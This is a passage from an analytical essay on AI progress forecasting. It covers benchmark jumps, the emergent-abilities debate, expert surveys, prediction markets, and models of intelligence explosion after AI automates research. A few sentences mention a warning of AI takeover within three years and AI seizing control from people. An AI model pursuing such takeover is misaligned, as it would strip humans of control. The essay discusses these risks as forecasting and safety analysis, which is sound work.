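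A flawed benchmark can also produce a jump by itself. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, scores barely moved for almost a year, and then Mythos Preview reached 93.9%, ten months ahead of trend. OpenAI had found in February that at least 16% of the problems were faulty, often because their tests rejected correct solutions. *How good is Mythos?* points out that a model could hardly exceed 84% without luck or some memory of the answers. This jump is therefore probably weak evidence of a jump in ability.

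The larger model best explains why the jump came in April, and a faster trend, which is partly catching up, best explains Anthropic's whole year. These explanations can both be true. If AI research now lets a company train larger models successfully, and those models then speed up the research, a series of jumps would look like a faster trend when measured over a longer period.

### How steady progress produces sudden abilities

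Even a smooth trend can bring an ability within reach suddenly. Many useful tasks consist of a long chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. The model has gone from useless to fairly useful, although its score on a test of single steps would rise only from 90% to 99%.

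The table shows what happens if the error rate halves at regular intervals.

| Errors per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |

Both columns describe the same progress. The last column doubles each time, as METR's time horizon does on a steady trend, while success on a particular 50-step task stays rare at first and then becomes common within a few halvings.

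One of the tests that made Mythos Preview famous was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had never finished, but its best attempt had reached step 28, so anyone counting completed steps would have anticipated the result. If all the steps were equally hard, a model with 90% reliability per step would finish only 3% of the time and would usually fail all ten attempts, while one with 96% reliability would succeed in about three of the ten.

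Real tasks do not fit the calculation exactly. With a constant error rate, a model's time horizon for 80% success should be about a third of its time horizon for 50%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long. Mistakes are evidently not spread evenly over tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks therefore contain an obstacle that a model cannot pass until it gains a particular skill, and averages over many tasks would give little warning before it does. Models can also notice and fix their own mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the calculation implies.

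### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about the same problem in 2022 and 2023 when comparing language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large ones had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. They listed dozens of cases, including arithmetic, where models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

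Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of the jumps. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn any credit, its score is the chance of getting one digit right multiplied by itself many times, as in the 50-step example. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise became gradual. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

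Later work revived part of the original claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a threshold, and then rose, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models specifically on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This shows that at least some emergent abilities are predictable, though the warning is short because the industry scales up so quickly.

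People had the same argument about Mythos Preview. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, pointed out that scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. He added that testing only whether an AI can do tasks above a certain difficulty can make any steady progress look sudden. Mowshowitz answered that such tasks are sometimes the ones that matter. A model that can almost break into a bank's network is harmless to the bank, so a test that gives no credit for near misses often describes the consequences better, although partial credit is a better basis for forecasts.

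### Benchmarks and real work

A smooth line on a benchmark shows steady progress only if equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure meets this condition. In his view, benchmark scores can rank models but cannot establish how much better one is than another, just as a ranking of runners does not give their speeds. A small rise in score could reflect an enormous gain in ability, or the reverse. He also suspects that the 2024 acceleration appears on both the ECI and the time horizon because the two measures share a flaw. If he is right, the shape of these trend lines cannot settle whether AI has progressed smoothly.

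The time horizon is measured in a natural unit, hours of human work, but the tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks involve no other people, that mistakes rarely have consequences, that a computer can score the answers, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar for software that people have to rely on.

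Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

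Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. He is right about the first. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in the same autumn that METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models, including the two that lead the ECI, did Epoch's work to the standard it expects of employees.

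His claim about the pace is weaker. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their October success rate fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If it fell by as much again with the next doubling, they would have managed about 24% on tasks of eight to sixteen hours, roughly their March result for two to four hours. Task length at that success rate would then have quadrupled in seven months, doubling every three and a half months, which is very close to METR's figure. This is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, researchers may have changed the work they give to agents, and Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. But the figures suggest that progress at real work has been neither flat nor sudden.

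### New methods and unreleased models

Every model on the trend lines is a large language model, and the only substantial change of method in the period, the introduction of reasoning, broke the trend. Fox warns in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that another such breakthrough would be hard to anticipate from the chart. Before September 2024, the best available straight line predicted gains of 6 points a year, with no sign that the rate would rise to 14.

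A brain-like method of the sort Byrnes expects would be especially hard to see. Both charts track the best score at each date, so a new method that rose from 60 to 150 on the ECI within a year would not show up while language models scored above 160. Unusually rapid improvement among weak systems would be a better sign, but a small project may never submit its early versions to the tests.

Public charts also omit models that companies keep private. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. By the time a model appears on a chart, its developer may have used it for months. Mythos Preview became known in April because Anthropic chose to announce it, even though it would not sell it. If Anthropic had not announced it, the public index would have shown no jump, only a rise of less than one point from GPT-5.5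 Pro in April to Claude Fable 5 in June.

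## What surveys, prediction markets and named forecasters estimate

Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI experts about the future of AI, and forecasting websites collect new estimates every day. Most of these estimates concern either when AGI will arrive or how fast AI will improve afterwards. An expected date does not show whether AGI will arrive abruptly, because someone who expects it in 2030 might expect steady progress until then or a breakthrough in the last month.

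### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; journal version 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 to take part. Of the roughly 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to answer.

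One question asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, assuming no major disruption to science. The 1,714 usable answers combined to a 10% chance that it would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Other questions, each with about 300 answers, were about the speed of progress after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans, the medians were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong.

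Respondents thought explosive technological progress was twice as likely as vastly superhuman AI two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two answers are compatible, because a huge number of AIs doing research at roughly human level could speed up technological progress before any one of them was far better than a person.

No question covered whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive abruptly. The two-year questions are about the period after HLMI arrives, so someone who expects it to arrive suddenly, as in Garfinkel's "brain in a box" scenario, could give the same answers as someone who expects gradual progress towards it, as in his "smooth expansion" scenario.

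The survey suggests that researchers treat when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and how fast AI will improve afterwards as separate questions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probabilities for the two years after HLMI stayed at 20% and 10%, the same as in 2016. Medians of round numbers can hide small changes, but researchers evidently came to expect HLMI much sooner without thinking a sudden acceleration after it was noticeably more likely.

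Respondents expected AI to do most of the 39 tasks within ten years, to install a house's wiring in 17 and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27. The spread of dates is an indirect hint that they expected gradual progress rather than one breakthrough that brings every ability at once, although it is also compatible with a late jump in generality after many narrow successes.

The answers are too inconsistent to be much more than weak evidence. The date for the mathematics problem, 2050, is three years after the date for machines that do every task better than people (HLMI). Respondents asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a median date of 2116 for full automation, 69 years after HLMI, although the two events are nearly the same. The format of the question also changed the answers. People who named a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave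 a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, suggests that survey respondents gave later dates for full automation because it also requires companies to deploy the technology. But Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so this explanation works only if many of them disregarded the instruction. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

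### A newer panel

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when RAND's review appeared in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a smaller panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026.

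Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though all these estimates concern when AGI arrives, not how abruptly.

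Experts on the panel also estimated the chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity (35%), agriculture (24%) or the rise of humans (11%). These figures depend jointly on when AGI arrives, how fast AI improves afterwards and how long people take to adopt it.

Panelists predicted that 23% of the panel would later choose a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality. The panel's first report wrongly described this as experts giving the scenario a 23% chance. These differ because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario and still think it has no chance of being the best description. A commenter on the forum page *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the institute corrected its wording after critics objected. The figure concerns the pace of progress up to 2030, not abrupt arrival or speed after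 AGI.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with odds of one in some number, and saw the odds of other unlikely events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public, but they have little to check their answers against when the event is unprecedented.

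### What named forecasters mean by their numbers

Christiano is the best-known defender of a gradual arrival, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning one in which growth fails his output-doubling test. He gave 10% to 20% to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky expects.

The table compares his estimates with those of other people whose arguments appeared earlier.

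| Forecaster | Probability | Event | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About 33% | Output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | Mixture |
| Christiano | 10–20% | A takeoff like the one Yudkowsky imagines | Mixture |
| Garfinkel | Below 10% | A large jump like the brain in a box | Abrupt arrival |
| Shah | About 5% | A huge jump at the point where AI reaches human level | Abrupt arrival |
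| Sempere | 30% | A large, robust discontinuity in AI at some time | A jump, but not necessarily to AGI |
| Garfinkel | Below 5% | A transition to radically faster change takes two years or less, if it happens | Mainly speed |

Christiano (33%) and Shah (5%) both expect a gradual arrival. Christiano's figure covers a broader event, because growth can fail his test without a jump in Shah's sense. The two estimates for abrupt arrival itself are 10% or lower, but both come from people who found the arguments for it weak. Yudkowsky and Byrnes would give far higher figures.

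Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Christiano told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His warning is not evidence that he now expects AGI to arrive abruptly, because AI could seize control from people after years of visible, gradual progress if nobody solved the safety problems in that time.

### Prediction platforms

Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines estimates that anyone can submit. Two of its questions ask for the date of AGI, one with a weak definition and one with a stronger one. Others ask how long superintelligence will take after weak AGI. These include one written by the user casens in 2021 and *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), which asks about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. The question most relevant to whether AGI's arrival will be a surprise is *50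 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*, which asks how long AGI will have existed before the public learns of it.

| Event | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Date of figure | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | July 2026 | Date of arrival |
| Stronger AGI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | July 2026 | Date of arrival |
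| From weak AGI to superintelligence | 30 months | 8 to 120 months | July 2025 | Mainly speed |
| From weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle | 22 months | 5 to 159 months | October 2025 | Mainly speed |
| From AGI's existence to public knowledge of it | 50 days | 9 days to 7 months | October 2024 | Secrecy at arrival |

The 38 months between the medians for weak and stronger AGI are not a reliable measure of how fast AI will improve once it is somewhat general, because the difference between two medians can be far from the median difference. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely: weak and stronger AGI arrive in 2026 and 2036, in 2027 and 2028, or in 2029 and 2030. The medians are 2027 and 2030, three years apart, but the gap is one year in two of the three scenarios.

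The definitions cause another problem. The weak question requires a single system to pass four specific tests, which is far less than doing all human work. The stronger one includes a robotics test, according to Sarma and colleagues, so slow progress in robotics could widen the gap between the two dates even if AI's reasoning improved extremely fast. Both questions also require developers to announce the system publicly, so AGI built in secret would not affect either date.

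Questions about the months after weak AGI measure speed more directly, but they set such a low bar for weak AGI that some of those months would come before AGI on a stricter definition. The median in casens's question fell from 42 months in November 2024 to almost 33 months in October 2025, when it had 332 forecasters. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) gives the July 2025 figures in the table. The combined forecast that month gave only a 1.2% chance that superintelligence would follow within about a day, and a 12% chance that it would take more than 50 years. Very few of these forecasters expect what Bostrom called a fast takeoff, one lasting minutes to days.

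The medians are inconsistent with one another. Adding the median gap of 33 months to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in about May 2030, half a year before the median date for the stronger AGI. Different people answered the questions at different times, and adding medians gives only an approximate result, but the inconsistency suggests that forecasters have not worked out a consistent timeline for the years around AGI.

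A forecast from only 60 people put the gap between AGI's creation and public knowledge of it at 50 days, with a 17% chance of more than about 14 months. The other questions don't cover this gap, which matters because a capable AI could exist for weeks before outsiders had any chance to react.

Small markets can be even less consistent. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, which had only about 20 traders, lets people bet play money on whether superintelligence will appear and transform the world within six months of AGI. The event also counts if the first AGI is already superintelligent, so the market mixes abrupt arrival with the speed of later improvement. Traders priced the event at 20% before 2030, which also depends on AGI arriving by then. They priced it at 1.3% before 2025 but 1.2% before 2026, although anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026.

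Sarma and colleagues explain why such errors can persist. Correcting a price on a distant event ties up a trader's money for years, and people with a stake in AI companies might want to distort the price. Questions on these platforms also need precise criteria, and a narrow set of tests is usually easier to meet than the broad idea of AGI, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

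### Forecasts that events overtook

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could settle soon. They chose the question of whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%.

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's statement that its model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access. The model was not a specialised mathematics program.

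Christiano had explained in advance how he would react if an AI won a gold medal. Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so observers who had trusted the two men equally could then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, though Christiano cautioned that neither had thought about the question for long. Christiano also said he might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, or by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. A rise to 50% would change the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which would be justified if a gold medal were about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that was not.

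Christiano's reason was that a win would suggest progress depends more on engineering effort than on steadily scaling up machine learning. But a general language model won, which fits steady scaling better than a win by a specialised program would have. He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated mathematics and there was little trend to extrapolate.

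Other forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares their estimates with what happened. Experts had put the probability of the olympiad gold at 8.6%, and superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

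Experts were therefore less surprised by AI, but across all the questions with known answers, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about some technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

More recent expert forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, the problems change over time, and later sets may be harder.

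Nobody seems to have been ready for the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each, in about 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Even an 81% chance over 15 years is only about 10% a year if the annual chance stays constant. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, followed in November 2026. It is not an exact test of the 2023 forecast, because that survey's question required AI to work without further human help.

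Some forecasts have been accurate, and others have predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on growth in AI revenue, and too high on how much the public would care. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project's scenario *AI 2027*, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues.

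### Late forecasts and abrupt progress

Experts' repeated failure to foresee major results does not show that AGI will arrive abruptly, because forecasters can also be wrong about smooth progress. If a measure has risen by 10 points a year for a decade and experts expect only 5 points next year, another 10-point rise will surprise them without any break in the trend.

The 13-year shift in the expected date of HLMI probably reflects a change in researchers' views rather than a sudden leap in AI abilities. Epoch AI dates the change of pace on its capabilities index to 2024, after both surveys, so measured progress was fairly steady when researchers changed their minds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys and may have shown many of them how far the technology had already come. Dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved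 later, which also suggests that researchers changed their view of the distant future.

The panel's forecast of AI's time horizon in 2026 seems to extend a trend that was already out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is almost exactly what the old trend of doubling every seven months predicts. At the pace METR reported in November, a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would be about 7.5 hours.

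However, on 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a result of 3.1 hours. That one model accounted for almost all the progress that experts had expected in the rest of the year. The error was therefore partly due to a late forecast and partly due to a jump of about one doubling. A doubling takes seven months at the old pace or three and a half at the new one, so the jump is far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

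An AI system reached silver-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in 2024, a year before the gold. Christiano had considered bronze or silver much more likely than gold, so the earlier result was a useful warning. The Millennium Prize forecasts are harder to interpret because a famous problem is either solved or not, and AI's mathematical ability might have grown smoothly before the solution without appearing in the record. The move from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months was extremely fast, but it does not show that the ability appeared in one step.

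A government that plans for high-level machine intelligence in 2047 because of a survey will be unprepared if the technology arrives in 2030, even if AI has improved smoothly. The surprise would come from relying on a bad forecast instead of watching the trend. Better measurement could prevent that kind of surprise, but not one caused by a real jump in capabilities.

It is hard to choose between forecasters by their records. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record of predicting AGI itself. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into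 whether the last step to AGI will be large.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, which is a good reason to trust trends for the next year or two. But Sarma and colleagues note that extending a trend assumes continuity, so the method cannot predict a break. Even a long record of accurate trend forecasts would show only that breaks had been rare while AI was below human level, not whether one will happen on the way to AGI.

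## Models of how fast AI improves after it automates AI research

People have done most AI research so far, and companies can hire only so many of them each year. If AI takes over the research, the supply of researchers will grow as AI improves. Several groups have built mathematical models of this feedback to estimate how fast AI would improve.

### The feedback equation

Most of the models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

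growth rate of *S* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is the level of AI software, measured as the amount of useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. *R* is the research effort, and *a* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

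With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows as the easy ideas run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the difference is 0.2, so each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Because the doubling times shrink by the same factor each time, they add up to a finite total, about 7.7 times the first one. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good in less than eight years.

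Accelerating growth can still be slow if the first doubling takes a long time. The table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time if the first doubling takes a month | Time if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 months | 10 years |
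| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20 months | 20 years |

Software that first doubles in a month and then improves more slowly reaches the same level in 20 months, years before software that first doubles in a year and then accelerates. Progress after AGI could therefore be extremely fast without an intelligence explosion.

The calculation so far assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and better software does not give them more chips for these experiments. Suppose research effort equals *T*^0.6 × *C*^0.4, where *T* is the amount of thinking and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If *C* is fixed, the exponent 0.8 shrinks to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is less than the 0.6 for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling then takes about 9% longer than the last, so the same numbers no longer produce an explosion. Better software could recover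 part of the loss by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, unless researchers need ever larger experiments to learn anything new.

Nobody in the field seems to expect software to become infinitely good, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how a minimum "generation time" would prevent it. This is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for the time an AI system takes to develop and train the next one. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so growth can't reach infinity however much each generation improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which Ord considers the normal case for this kind of feedback.

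How soon this limit matters depends on the starting pace. In the example with a difference of 0.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, software would improve about 260,000-fold before a doubling took less than a month. A minimum generation time of a month would barely affect progress until near that point, but it would slow progress from the start if the first doubling took a month.

### Estimates of the returns to research

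The researcher Tom Davidson has worked on two models that cover different periods. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the earlier one, the Full Takeoff Model, which starts from the computing power needed to train an AI as capable as a human brain. The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more computing power AI needs to do all of them than to do 20%. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, so AI can do the remaining tasks sooner. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he assumed, and updating the model with newer data moves its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model also covers the period after full automation, but Davidson does not claim that it models that period well.

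Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) examines how far software can improve without more chips after AI has fully automated AI research. This depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the feedback equation, *r* equals λ divided by β, and growth accelerates if *r* is above 1.

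In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI compared published estimates of *r* with his own, which he calculated from recent growth rates. AI models' efficiency at a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. His estimate of *r* is the ratio of the logarithms of these two figures, 1.07. The last column of the table converts each central estimate into doubling times, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

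| Basis of the estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
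| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |

Four of the five ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether software progress would accelerate by itself. The central estimates mostly suggest a mild acceleration. All the estimates come from periods when people did the research, and AI systems might be better or worse than people at finding the remaining ideas.

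Tadepalli also objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because that implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore has two conditions for an explosion. AI has to become capable of a growing share of research tasks, or the people doing the remaining tasks will limit the pace of research. It also has to become efficient enough for the same chips to run more and more AI researchers. Otherwise, the same computing power is spread over more tasks and produces little more research.

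Tadepalli used METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks. He calculated that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. In his central estimate, that is easily fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency only just meets its condition. Both conditions held in 49% of the 200,000 combinations of plausible values he tried. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges of values to cover the published evidence.

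Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI becomes more efficient. In the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency gains, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing the exact growth of the time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty, although it gets close attention in public debate. Because Tadepalli left out the computing power needed for experiments, an explosion could fail to happen even if both of his conditions held.

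### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025 that covers the whole path from current AI to superintelligence in three stages.

- **Coding.** The model extends METR's time horizon and adjusts it for changes in computing power, staff and help from AI. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of an AGI project.
- **Research judgment.** AI gets better at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, which the project calls "research taste". The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete.
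- **Feedback.** AI improves itself without human help. In this model, AI counts as superintelligent when it is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Automated coding matters less and less in the later stages, because it lets a company write experiments faster but does not supply the chips to run them. Better judgment gets more out of each experiment, so the model can produce an explosion even with a fixed number of chips if judgment improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

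If judgment were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last in the median simulation. Doublings became faster in 38% of simulations. The project's earlier model, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, and doublings sped up at least that much in only 17% of the new simulations. The full model predicts faster progress than these figures suggest because it also includes a growing supply of chips.

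Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, ran it with his estimates and then adjusted the results using his own judgment. The table gives his figures for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

| Time | Model | After Lifland's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The chance of reaching superintelligence within three years rose from 43% to 60%, with most of the increase in the second and third years. Lifland's main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer than software research, so they would rarely matter within a year, but they could still bring superintelligence within three if better judgment was not enough. He also thought that companies with a huge supply of AI researchers would move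 to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had limited trust in the model's dates and even less in its estimates of takeoff speed. He expected little new evidence about speed within a year and thought disagreements about how to build such a model mattered more than the exact values in it. The earlier forecasts were also not fully independent of the story they supported. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that changing the pace of events in *AI 2027* would have taken a lot of work, so the forecasts of dates and takeoff mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

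### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, some of which strongly affect its forecasts. One determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa of METR wanted a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to such guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes the resulting model, which has eight parameters.

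Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions: AI would automate a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, it could not make up for a missing task by doing more of another, and its judgment would not improve separately from its other skills. The median simulation still passed 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations had 300 to 3,000 times the research output of an ordinary year today, and software at least 1,000 times as efficient as today's.

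Kwa's assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion as the source of this progress. Even at the most favourable end of his ranges, doubling software efficiency speeds up research by about 18% near full automation, while further improvements become at least 23% harder. The feedback would fade if companies stopped adding chips and staff, but Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold and human staff doubles each year until 2029, and that both keep growing afterwards at a slower rate.

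Kwa uses the model to estimate when AI will automate research, but not to predict how long superintelligence would take after that. He thinks progress could be faster than his model predicts if AI developed far better research judgment than people. He also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That is a strong claim, because the models share many assumptions and Kwa could not test his against past progress, since AI had automated very little research.

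### The revisions of 2026

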